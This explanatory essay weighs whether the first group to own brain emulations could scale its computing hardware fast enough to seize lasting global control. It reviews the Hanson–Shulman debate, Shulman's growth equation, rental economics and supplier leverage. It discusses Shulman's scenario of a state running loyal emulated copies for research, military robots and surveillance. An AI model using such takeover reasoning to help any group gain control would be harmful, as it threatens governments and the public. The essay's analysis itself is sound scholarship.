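# Hardware limits on how fast the first maker of brain emulations could scale up

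## What an emulated worker is and why copies need hardware

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Older texts call it an "upload" or an "em". Nobody has built one. If somebody did, it could do any job a person can do through a screen and keyboard, and its owner could run many copies at once, each starting with the same skills and memories.

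In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, debated whether the first company, team or state to own working emulations (the first mover) could turn a short lead over its rivals into control over everyone. The answer depends in good part on hardware, because each running copy needs a computer, and the first mover would have to build, buy, rent or seize those computers.

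### What an emulation requires

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation gives them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report uses the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. An emulation would have the memory or would report that it had none. This difference would matter to an employer because much of a worker's value lies in handling situations that no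 record covers.

Building an emulation takes a scan of the brain, a model of how neurons behave, and a computer to run the result.

With present methods, scanning a brain destroys it. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. It leaves out a lot, including the exact strength of each synapse (the junction between two neurons), the delay across it and the electrical properties of the neurons themselves (Patrick Mineault, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026).

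The neuron model has to supply what the map lacks. A common simple choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which obeys one equation:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R · I(t)

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V₀ its resting value, I(t) the current arriving from other neurons, R the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, V drops back, and the neurons downstream receive a pulse. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments or track each type of ion channel. All these models need the right values for their constants, which researchers usually find by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until it fires as they do. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future. Building a human emulation would therefore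 probably require inferring how a neuron behaves from its shape, wiring and molecules, which nobody has yet managed to do.

Finally, the computer must hold the state of every neuron and synapse in memory, update them all many times a second and carry the pulses between its processors. How much hardware is already available when the first emulation works depends partly on which of the three pieces arrives last.

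### Where the work stands at the end of 2026

Emulation has come furthest in worms and flies. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped ten individuals completely. Models that join the worm's wiring to a simulated body reproduce some basic behaviours. But the best recordings cover only about half of its neurons and last only a few minutes, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay by Schons, the physician who led the 2025 survey.

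In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a fruit fly model with roughly 140,000 neurons, wired according to a real connectome. As Mineault describes it, every neuron had identical constants, and the strength of each connection was its synapse count, with a plus or minus sign, times a single number that the group found by trial and error. Despite this simplicity, when the group sent sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The group had silenced most of the model brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, and the model did not reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

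In March 2026 a demonstration of the first "uploaded" fly, by the start-up Eon Systems, drew millions of views. The virtual insect walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined the Berkeley model to an existing model of a fly's body. A handful of output neurons acted somewhat like a steering wheel and pedals, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. Learning and hormonal changes were largely missing. The Carboncopies Foundation, a group that promotes brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body like this can turn even random signals into plausible walking, so the video could not show whether the brain model was right. Both accounts describe the same mechanics, and a system that works this way is not an upload.

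The scans did improve in 2026. In September an international consortium published a map of the complete central nervous system of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes it as the largest whole-brain connectome to date and puts the human labour at the equivalent of 44 years. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, still joined to the brain, so modellers can now try to drive a virtual body through the animal's own motor wiring. Hobbyists soon made demonstrations in which the map appeared to play video games. Most of those whose code Mineault could find did not run the whole loop from sensation to movement, which he regards as an open research problem.

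Researchers at Janelia, Harvard and Google have also mapped the wiring of a vertebrate brain. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* project combines the wiring of a young zebrafish's whole brain with recordings of the same animal's neurons while it behaved. Modellers need such paired data to learn how structure determines function, and until now they have had very little of it.

Nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes a US National Institutes of Health programme that aims to map the entire mouse brain. The programme's nearer goal is to scan about a thirtieth of the brain by 2028. Costs are falling quickly. A 2023 report for the Wellcome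 Trust estimated that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse brain. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough for the whole map, thanks to better tracing software and a technique that swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve it.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Researchers have imaged only one cubic millimetre of human cortex at the resolution of synapses, and they had fully proofread 104 of its neurons by the time of the 2025 survey. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that now do most AI work). It ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The run tested computers more than it modelled any particular person, because the team guessed most of the wiring from a brain scan far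 too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

Forecasts put human brain emulation decades away. Schons suggests a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he allows that the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, likewise put human emulation a few decades away, and fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away. The events of 2026 give little reason to move the human date. Researchers at Stanford University plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on five years of new data, a project that The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covered in November. Such a model could easily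 turn out to be a simulation in the sense above.

Advanced AI could bring these dates forward. Schons doubts it will do so by much, because the slow steps involve handling tissue and waiting on chemistry. His argument is stronger for scanning than for the other steps. Tracing neurons and fitting the neuron models are computational tasks, and Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER has already cut human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If AI systems also came to run the laboratories, the main reason to expect several decades would no longer hold.

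Schons also expects the first human-scale model to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many brains. A generic brain would not start with a lawyer's or an engineer's training. People who argue about first movers assume a further step, either a model of one skilled person or a generic model that someone has taught a trade.

### Copying is cheap and running is not

A finished emulation is a file. Schons estimates that a simple human-scale model needs one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which a single data-centre link of 100 gigabits per second could transfer in one to three days. The raw images from the scan would be about a million times larger, but nobody needs them once the model works. So the first emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars to make, and its file almost nothing to copy.

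A computer has to simulate each running copy separately, because two copies working on different tasks receive different inputs and soon differ in every part of their state. Copies also can't easily share memory, because an emulation's synapses change as it learns and each copy has to store its own. A chatbot company, by contrast, can serve many customers from one stored set of parameters, because answering a question does not change the parameters. With today's processors, one human-scale model would probably fill a large data centre, though estimates of the hardware needed per emulation differ enormously.

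The number of workers then follows from a division. Let H be the hardware base, meaning all the computing hardware that the first mover can actually use at a given time, and let h be the hardware that one real-time emulation needs, one that thinks at the speed of a living human. The number of real-time workers is

N = H / h

If the owner runs the emulations at s times human speed, each needs about s times as much computing, and the number falls to

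N = H / (h × s)

Hardware that can run 1,000 workers in real time could instead run 100 at ten times human speed, or 10,000 at a tenth of human speed. The total thinking per day stays the same. Fast workers suit problems where each step depends on the last, as in much design and research, while slow ones suit work that is easy to divide.

The exchange between speed and number of workers breaks down at both very low and very high speeds. A slowed emulation does less arithmetic per second but must still store all its synapses, so where memory is the limit, slowing the emulations makes room for few extra workers. At high speeds, the processors spend their time waiting for one another's signals, which was the main reason the Fudan model ran so slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between processors, rather than raw arithmetic, as the main hardware limits on models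 of mammal brains. H and h therefore stand for whichever resource runs out first.

### How computing power reaches a user

The first mover can raise N by increasing H or by using better software to reduce h. Increasing H depends on a long supply chain. Chip factories buy their machines from equipment makers, the most important of which is the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of the advanced chip factories. Other factories, mainly owned by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Companies such as Nvidia design the processors, pay the factories to make them and sell the finished product. Data centre operators install the processors by the thousand, with power and cooling, and either use them or rent them out by the hour. A customer can rent computing time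 within minutes if any is available, but a new data centre commonly takes a year or more to build and a new chip factory several years.

### Takeover, and why speed matters

Takeover here means that one group gains lasting control over all others, including governments. A large commercial lead falls short of this, because a company that earned most of the world's profits from emulated labour would still pay taxes and obey courts, and could lose its position to a later competitor.

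The speed of scaling matters because the first mover has only until its rivals develop their own emulations to build a lead. Suppose it starts with hardware for 1,000 real-time workers and its rivals are six months behind. When they arrive, it will have about 1,400 workers if its hardware doubles every year, or 64,000 if it doubles every month. Growth may also speed up further growth, since emulated workers can earn money to buy more hardware or rewrite the software so that each of them needs less of it. Slower growth gives everybody else more time to react. Rivals can finish their own scans, sellers of computing can raise their prices or stop selling, and a government can send in the police.

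## The case that the first team could get the hardware and pull away

The debate began when Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, imagined many well-funded projects racing to build an emulation, with the winner hardly more than a year ahead of the next. The winner would work on making its emulations cheaper, and somebody would start selling the emulations' labour once it cost less than human labour. The winner's owners might earn trillions of dollars, but Hanson found it hard to see how they could get far enough ahead to take over the world.

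Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments. He described a leading country, with a large share of the world's computers, that develops emulations in something like the Manhattan Project. It scans only people with the right skills and proven loyalty, then clears its server farms to run copies of them. Some copies do research at a thousand or more times human speed, while others operate military robots and watch the population. The research copies do billions of person-years of work, and the country soon extends its control to the rest of the planet. Copies of the same person would start with the same aims, and the country could preserve those aims by regularly restoring saved versions. Hanson doubted that copies would stay so united.

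The same day, Shulman's post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* described how this could happen. A "hard takeoff" is a rise in ability so fast that nobody else has time to respond.

### When engineers stop being the scarce input

Shulman's argument starts when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper to run than a human engineer is to hire. Until then, progress depends on human staff. A billion-dollar project might employ thousands of scientists and engineers, of very uneven quality, who have spent years learning its particular design. Even with more money, the project could not quickly hire more people like them, because outsiders lack that knowledge.

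Once emulations are cheap enough, the project can copy its best engineers, along with all they know about the design. If the work requires a subject the engineer never studied, the project can run one copy at high speed until it has learned the subject, then duplicate that copy. Computing hardware therefore replaces expert staff as the limit on research.

Shulman adds that human engineers would still be making good progress at this point, since their progress brought the cost down. He argues that a workforce hundreds or thousands of times larger should then achieve a great deal, even with diminishing returns. This is reasonable, but it shows only that progress had not yet stopped. Hanson expects efficiency to improve easily by several orders of magnitude and then become hard to improve further, and the project might have already made most of the easy improvements to bring the cost below human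 wages.

Hanson replied that other rich groups could simply pay for research of their own. Shulman thought a dollar would buy far more research for the one group that could turn rented computers into engineers. That group would also have good reason to keep the design to itself for a while, because once it sold the technology, others would copy it and end a monopoly that was becoming more valuable by the month. The economist James Miller objected that a rival with good prospects could raise whatever money it needed, so the leader would have no financial advantage. Shulman answered that lenders would have to believe that contracts would still hold after such an upheaval. Even if the rival got the money, it would be spending it on scarce human experts, and the leader would still have its head start.

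Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) later described ways to get more work out of the same hardware. Because people work much better at some times than at others, the owner could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The owner could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and keep those that learned best. Both practices work only if the emulations are willing to be deleted, and many people would not be.

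### Where the hardware would come from

Shulman describes three routes to the hardware. A government that backs the project could assign it a large part of the country's server farms. A private firm could sell its emulations' work, at first in forms that need no contact with the buyer, such as games or books, and spend the income on more computing. Or a few wealthy backers and heads of companies could provide time on machines they already control. Shulman considers the first most likely because he thinks any government that understood the technology would take over a firm that had it.

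In *Billion Dollar Bots*, another post from that day, Miller also argued that a group with $300 million to spend on hardware would do better to rent computing time when demand is low than to buy a computer. If it needed only a thousand hours to prove that its emulation works, the same money would rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for that time.

In this example, an hour's rent is about one ten-thousandth of the purchase price, so a customer who rented around the clock would pay the full price in about 14 months. Renting therefore suits short bursts of work. Six weeks, or about a thousand hours, would cost about a tenth of the purchase price. If a first mover could get decisive results in weeks, it could do so on rented machines that it could never afford to buy.

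However, Miller was describing a demonstration, and Shulman's argument may start much later. Miller guessed that the first emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. A thousand hours of computing would then produce a hundred hours of thought, at $3 million per hour of thought. To compete with an engineer who earns $100 an hour, the emulation would have to become 30,000 times cheaper. Miller expects governments to put trillions of dollars into their own projects once cheap emulations are clearly on the way, so the leader might have serious competition by the time its emulations could compete with engineers. The time between the demonstration and that point would be much shorter if hardware were already cheap when the first emulation worked.

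The wage comparison also doesn't determine how many copies the first mover could run. Shulman wrote that a national government could run "many millions" of them at once, because each would cost less than a highly paid human. But if one emulated engineer costs $200,000 a year in computing, a million of them would need hardware that rents for $200 billion a year and, at Miller's ratio of rent to price, costs about $230 billion to buy. Running many millions would require either a very large stock of computers or emulations that cost far less than an engineer's salary.

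The price of computing might also rise. In the 2010 paper, Shulman expects that in an open market people would keep making copies until higher computing prices and lower wages eliminated the profit. A group with sole control of the design could rent computing at ordinary prices for longer, at least until its own demand raised them.

### Shulman's growth equation

Shulman put the feedback between research and hardware into a short equation. Let s be the stock of knowledge, meaning the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have so far spent on improving the design. H is again the hardware base, and e is the number of real-time researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as s grows. (Shulman writes h for the hardware base, and e is the inverse of the hardware that one emulation needs.) The number of researchers at work is then H · e(s), and each of them adds one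 researcher-year per year:

ds/dt = H · e(s)

Shulman treats H as fixed in the short run, so all the growth comes from better software.

What happens next depends on how e responds to s. A simple assumption is a power law, e = k · s^λ, where k is a constant. Each doubling of knowledge then multiplies the number of researchers the same hardware can run by 2^λ, which is 2 if λ is 1 but only about 1.4 if λ is 1/2.

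Let s₀ be the knowledge at the start and N₀ the number of emulated researchers at the start. Their ratio, T = s₀/N₀, is the time that this first workforce would need to put in as much research as everyone before it, if it never grew. The solution for any λ other than 1 is

s(t) = s₀ · [1 + (1 − λ) · t/T]^(1/(1 − λ))

and for λ = 1 it is

s(t) = s₀ · exp(t/T)

When λ is below 1, knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When λ is exactly 1, every doubling takes 0.69 × T. When λ is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at time T/(λ − 1). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) derives the same three kinds of growth for AI systems that improve AI. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The result means only that the formula must stop being accurate before T/(λ − 1).

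H appears in these solutions only through T. With ten times the hardware, N₀ is ten times as large and T is a tenth as long, so the project reaches every level of knowledge in a tenth of the time, but the curve keeps its shape. Whether successive doublings get faster or slower depends on λ, so a first mover whose doublings are slowing can't reverse that trend by buying computers.

The equation contains no threshold at which more hardware turns slow growth into an explosion, although Shulman's own description suggests one. He wrote that steady doubling needs a different function e(s) for each amount of hardware, that self-improvement would slow to a crawl with much less hardware, and that ten times more would give "an immediate explosion of improvement". His description is right if one has a particular pace in mind, such as a doubling every month.

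The pace still matters a great deal, because rivals will keep working in the meantime. Suppose people have spent 10,000 researcher-years on the design, for instance 2,000 people for five years. T is then 3.65 days if the first mover can run a million emulated researchers, and 50 years if it can run 200. The table gives the time until knowledge doubles and the time until the same hardware can run a hundred times as many researchers.

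| λ | Knowledge doubles, starting with 1 million | Workforce × 100, starting with 1 million | Knowledge doubles, starting with 200 | Workforce × 100, starting with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 days | 2 years | 41 years | 9,900 years |
| 1 | 2.5 days | 17 days | 35 years | 230 years |
| 2 | 1.8 days | 3.3 days | 25 years | 45 years |

The smaller workforce takes 5,000 times as long in every row because it has a 5,000th of the researchers. Two hundred emulations would in fact be a minor addition to the thousands of people already on the project. The value of λ hardly affects the first doubling but makes a very large difference later.

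With λ at 1, the first mover needs about 14,000 emulated researchers to double its knowledge within a six-month lead, and about 46,000 to multiply it by ten. At $200,000 a year each, 14,000 researchers would cost $1.4 billion for the six months. A large company could afford that. It could spend the same on human engineers, but it would not find 14,000 who already knew the design. So Shulman's argument has some force even without millions of copies, although a takeover within days would require them.

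Nobody has measured λ for emulations. The closest figures come from AI research, where economists estimate the returns to research effort. As with λ, progress speeds up if this value is above 1 and fades if it is below. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though in two of them the range of uncertainty extends well below 1. The paper also warns that the estimates come from years in which computing grew very quickly, so the true value could be lower with fixed hardware, which is the case Shulman's equation describes.

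λ would not stay constant. If Hanson is right that the easy improvements come first, it would start high and fall towards zero as the software approached the best the hardware allows. If the software could become at most a thousand times more efficient, and λ stayed at 1 until then, a million researchers would become a billion in about 25 days. After that, adding more would require more machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who took part in the debate, doubted that engineers could get even a thousandfold improvement without understanding how the emulated brain works. If they did understand it, he argued, they could make the emulations smarter as well as more efficient. The equation leaves out that possibility, which would favour the first mover further.

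### Whether research needs only minds

The equation also treats a million researchers as a million times as productive as one. To produce the 2.5-day doubling, the first mover would have to split the equivalent of a five-year project for 2,000 people into a million pieces that each take one researcher less than four days, and have them all done at the same time. Much research can't be divided like this, because researchers can't choose the next step until they know the result of the last one.

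The economist Philip Trammell studies this problem for automated research in general in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that two copies of the same blueprint are worth no more than one, so extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things and then combine the results. The available tools limit how many researchers a project can use at any given time. If better tools raise that limit as quickly as the workforce grows, the usual growth models hold. If the limit rises more slowly, explosive growth takes longer to arrive, or growth never gets beyond an ordinary steady rate. Trammell expects automated research to speed up progress greatly in either case, but says hardly anyone has measured how fast the limit rises.

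The owner of emulations can avoid part of this problem by running fewer of them at a higher speed. Instead of a million researchers in real time, the first mover could run 1,000 at a thousand times human speed, if its processors are fast enough. Each would then get ten years of thinking time in 3.65 days, and a team of 1,000 working for ten years is a normal way to organise a project. But if emulations can't run faster than people, Trammell's objection applies in full.

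Copies also tend to think alike. Trammell makes this point about AI models, whose instances make closely correlated errors, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shulman's plan makes this problem worse because it tries to keep the workforce loyal by copying only a few carefully chosen people. A first mover who wants more varied ideas has to scan more people and trust all of them.

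Putting an improvement to use also takes time. In Shulman's equation, every discovery immediately makes the whole workforce more efficient, but a real project would have to write the new software, test it and move its workers over to it. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time and proves that growth can't reach infinity by any fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be very fast. In the example with a million researchers and λ at 1, if the project updates its workers once a week, knowledge doubles every 4.5 days on average instead of every 2.5. If it updates them once a month, the average is about nine and a half days. Delays of this size would not be enough for a rival six months behind to catch up.

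Research also needs experiments, and AI companies provide some evidence on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing to run them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from how research computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing, but if it is below 1, a shortage of computing eventually holds back any number of researchers. When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing, the estimate was 2.58. When they counted the experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, it was indistinguishable from zero, which would make extra researchers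 useless without extra experiments. The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing and assumed, based on one report about OpenAI, that it was always a third of training computing. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this question mixed. Researchers can already predict some results from very small tests, but these may reveal little about what works in the largest models. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) re-examined an estimate that AI assistance had caused 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research, and put the share below 50% after allowing for the extra computing that the company would have wanted for experiments. The calculation uses a formula in which progress is proportional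 to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If that formula applied to emulation research and the computing for experiments stayed fixed, a million researchers would make progress only about 110 times as fast as 200 researchers, despite being 5,000 times as numerous.

The need for experiments would probably limit an emulation project less than it limits an AI company. Full-size tests of the largest AI models keep getting more expensive because the models keep growing, whereas a human brain stays the same size. A typical experiment would simplify some part of the emulation, then run it to see whether it still thinks normally. Any improvement that doubles the number of workers the project can run on its machines also doubles the number of these tests it can run. Setting aside half of the hardware for tests would halve the workforce and double T, but the curve would keep its shape.

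Some tests also take a long time no matter how many computers the team has. Testing whether an emulation that uses less computing power stays sane for a year means running it through a year of experience, which takes nine hours at a thousand times human speed and a full year at human speed. Other questions require research on real brains. If the emulations learned badly because the neuron model was missing something, the project would have to go back to studying living tissue, and extra computing power could not speed up that work.

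## The case that rivals, prices and suppliers would hold the first team back

Hanson doubts that emulations would lead to a takeover because he sees them as another technology that succeeds by costing less, and companies and countries usually adopt such technologies for profit. In *The economics of brain emulations*, Hanson (2009) complained that technologists mostly rely on amateur intuitions about society when they predict an invention's social effects. He thinks anyone who expects emulations to lead to conquest has to explain why they differ from earlier inventions.

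### Why the lead would be short

Hanson bases his estimate of a lead of about a year on how he expects investors to behave. Once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, he thinks dozens of groups will try. Most will fail within a decade, since few investors tolerate losses for longer, and the remaining groups will learn from each failure what to avoid. When one group succeeds, its closest rivals will already know much of what it knows. They would fall far behind only if they had chosen a completely different method and had to start again, and Hanson can't imagine there being many different methods. News of a working emulation, even a very expensive one, would also bring the rivals much more money.

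Hanson also expects secrets to leak. He argues that the largest leads in history, such as that of humans over other animals, lasted because the losing side could not copy what the winners had learned. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them. Shulman answered that companies such as Google often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. He added that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but kept its secrets from Nazi Germany much better. Hanson had not claimed that nobody can keep a secret, but if a first mover could take over within weeks, a few months of secrecy would be enough. Leaks therefore protect rivals only if scaling up is slow.

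Selling emulated labour would take time too. Hanson allows months or years for regulators to approve it, for the owner to learn how to market it and for employers to reorganise their work around it. The first team to build an emulation may not be the first to sell one, and yet another team may be the first to make them cheap. Building one may depend on a few scientific insights, but making it cheap takes thousands of small improvements and good management. Hanson's example is Doug Engelbart, the computer pioneer, who saw early on that computer tools could help people make better computer tools but could not turn this insight into lasting success for his team. The comparison is imperfect because Engelbart's tools helped engineers but could not replace them, as emulations might.

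In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson expects emulations to displace almost all human workers "over a short period" because they are such close substitutes for people. The two predictions are compatible if sales start slowly and then accelerate. Rivals would then have time to catch up, but only while few emulations were at work.

A one-year lead may also be a long one if the emulations run fast. Yudkowsky imagined a team only one day ahead whose emulations, running at 10,000 times human speed, would do 27 years of thinking before anyone else had a working emulation. He assumed computers built atom by atom, far beyond anything available, and agreed that emulations running at a hundredth of human speed would give their owner no special advantage. The value of a lead therefore depends on how much computing the leader can use during it.

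### Whether copies would act as one

Hanson accepted that a takeover was possible if there were a strong world government or a powerful cartel. Shulman replied that an owner of emulations could make a cartel by copying one person. Hanson pointed out that twins fight and that ideologues split into factions. He also expected companies to choose people for their sanity and earning power, and saw no reason to expect such people to be unusually loyal. Shulman thought that even a profit-seeking company would want a united workforce, and might scan the chief executive's family and close friends.

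In his 2010 paper, Shulman predicted "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. In his example, a first strike would destroy the enemy in a war, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. People who cared about their own survival would not strike, but a superorganism might, because it already deletes and replaces its members every day.

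Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that successful organisms and organisations share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species, and a firm's staff agree more than a nation's citizens. Property, contracts and trade can often help people with different values coordinate well, while identical values don't guarantee good coordination. An emulation could agree before its creation to stop running when it can no longer pay for its hardware, so its owner could get a worker who accepts deletion without needing a fanatic.

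Hanson also thought that keeping copies alike would make them less productive. If the owner keeps one master version and deletes every copy after a short job, the copies never become specialists, and nobody may know how to merge what different copies have learned into one mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Selecting for extreme loyalty might also reduce other qualities, such as mental agility. He conceded that copies of the same highly trained worker would coordinate "a bit better", but saw no reason for this to extend to much larger groups.

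His later work makes the advantage look larger. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) predicted that copies of one person would trust each other more than identical twins do, and would act as a unit in finance and politics. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) described a 341-person organisation in which one manager, running 21 times as fast, replaces the top 21 managers and spends far less time in meetings. Even so, he expected politics to consist of shifting coalitions among many such groups of copies, with no single group in charge.

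Hanson's comparison with species and nations is weaker for a takeover than for a whole civilisation. A first mover needs its workers to keep secrets and follow orders only until its position is secure, and copies made last week have had little time to grow apart. The loss of learning is a more serious problem, but the owner can reduce it by training one specialist for each subject and making all later copies from that version. The owner then loses only what those copies learn on the job and fail to write down. A workforce copied from a few people would still be unusually vulnerable to defection, because a rival's offer that persuaded one copy would probably work on many others.

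### What it costs to use one's own emulations

The first mover's other supposed advantage was cheap research. Hanson objected that other rich groups could pay for research too. Yudkowsky answered that whoever had the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research, and Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost.

The opportunity cost of using something is what its owner could otherwise have earned from it. A hotel owner who sleeps in the best room pays no bill but loses a night's rent. Likewise, an emulation that does research for its owner can't work for a paying customer, and Hanson counts the lost income as the real cost of the research. Yudkowsky said that the owner would get researchers at wholesale prices while everybody else paid retail. Hanson replied that if this were such an advantage, companies would merge into large groups that bought everything from themselves.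 Companies that do so usually suffer from bad internal pricing and would work better as separate firms.

Which of them is right depends on how much hardware the first mover has. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50,000 a year in computing, and an equally good human engineer costs $200,000. If the first mover has hardware for 1,000 emulations and can rent them all out at $200,000 each, it makes $150 million a year after paying for the computing. If it moves 100 of them to its own research, it loses $20 million a year in rent, which is what 100 human engineers would cost. In this case Hanson is right, and the first mover has more money than its rivals but its research is no cheaper.

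Now suppose the first mover has hardware for 20,000 emulations, but customers want only 2,000 in the first year because the idea is still new to them. The other 18,000 can do research for $900 million in computing, without reducing its rental income. A rival would have to pay $3.6 billion for as many human engineers. The first mover could cut its price to attract more customers, but it would then earn less from the 2,000 emulations it already rents out. A sole seller would stop adding customers once the next one added less revenue than the $50,000 it costs to run another emulation. Yudkowsky and Shulman are right in this case, and Hanson's own prediction of slow sales makes this case more likely.

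The comparison with ordinary companies also fails because outsiders can't buy what the first mover is using. Yudkowsky noted that many software companies sell a service but keep its source code private. An emulated engineer who knows the secret design is worth more to its owner than to a customer, who could benefit from that knowledge only if the owner revealed the secret.

If Miller is right that a rival with good prospects can borrow, the rival could raise the $3.6 billion, though hiring 18,000 engineers would push up their wages. But lenders would have to believe that the rival could make a profit. Once two groups sell emulated labour, competition might push its price down towards the $50,000 cost of computing, leaving the rival little income to repay the loan. A rival government could ignore that problem if it wanted emulations for its own security.

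Shulman's doubt that contracts would still hold is at least as much of a problem for the first mover as for its rivals. He pointed out that a firm borrowing to leap ahead could offer absurdly high interest, but that if it succeeded, its creditors could no longer force it to pay through the courts. A lender who believed Shulman's whole argument would be especially reluctant to lend to the group most likely to take over, and a company selling that group chips on credit should have the same worry.

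### What the sellers of hardware could do

In 2008 Hanson listed "relations with key suppliers" among the things that would decide which project did best, but he didn't explain what suppliers might do. His chapter summaries for *The Age of Em* do not mention chipmakers refusing to sell to a first mover or overcharging it, and the book usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. His 2012 talk deliberately covered the period after the transition, when a first mover would already have won or lost its chance. The argument that suppliers could prevent a takeover therefore has to be pieced together from separate remarks.

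In his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, which he reposted during the debate, Hanson argues that progress in each part of the economy depends on progress in all the others. He thinks people who write about the future overlook this when they imagine groups that can do nearly everything for themselves, like a small tribe. A small group could grow to control everything only if it had a technology that was both very powerful and independent of the rest of the economy.

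Yudkowsky, who disagreed with Hanson about most of this, made a similar point about computers. He guessed that if somebody sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union could not use it to take over the world, because the computing industry "relies on a supply chain of chip factories". But the owner of a machine that could build anything, including copies of itself, would need no suppliers. Hanson doubted that automation would make owners this independent, because automated factories might still specialise and ship parts to one another.

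A team that can emulate brains would not necessarily know how to make chips. Its emulated engineers could study the subject, but they would still need factories that take years to build. Hanson expects large efficiency gains from better software to become hard to find. Further growth would then require more hardware, and only a few companies make the best hardware. Those companies have other customers, so they could charge the team more or refuse to sell to it.

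Higher prices would reduce the first mover's advantage in research. In the example above, hardware that rents for $50,000 a year runs an engineer worth $200,000. A single seller that knew this could charge nearly $200,000. The first mover's 18,000 researchers would then cost about $3.6 billion a year, as much as human ones, although they would still know the design better. Several competing sellers would find it harder to charge so much. But if the first mover wanted a large share of the world's hardware, its own demand would raise the price. Suppose AI companies can earn $80,000 a year from the same hardware. The first mover would have to offer more than that to get it, and still more to outbid users with more valuable work. It could afford to, because it earns $200,000 from each unit, so prices alone would slow it down but not stop it.

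A seller's refusal would stop the first mover from adding machines, and might cost the seller surprisingly little. A seller who turned down $200,000 from the first mover and accepted $80,000 from an AI company would lose $120,000 a year on each unit but would stay in business. If the seller thought a takeover likely, the extra money would be worth less, because the new rulers could confiscate it. The seller might instead ask for a copy of the emulation or a share of the company. A copy could let it become a rival, which would spread the technology much as Hanson expects. If it took a share, it might become a partner, and the two companies could form the kind of powerful cartel that he thought could take over.

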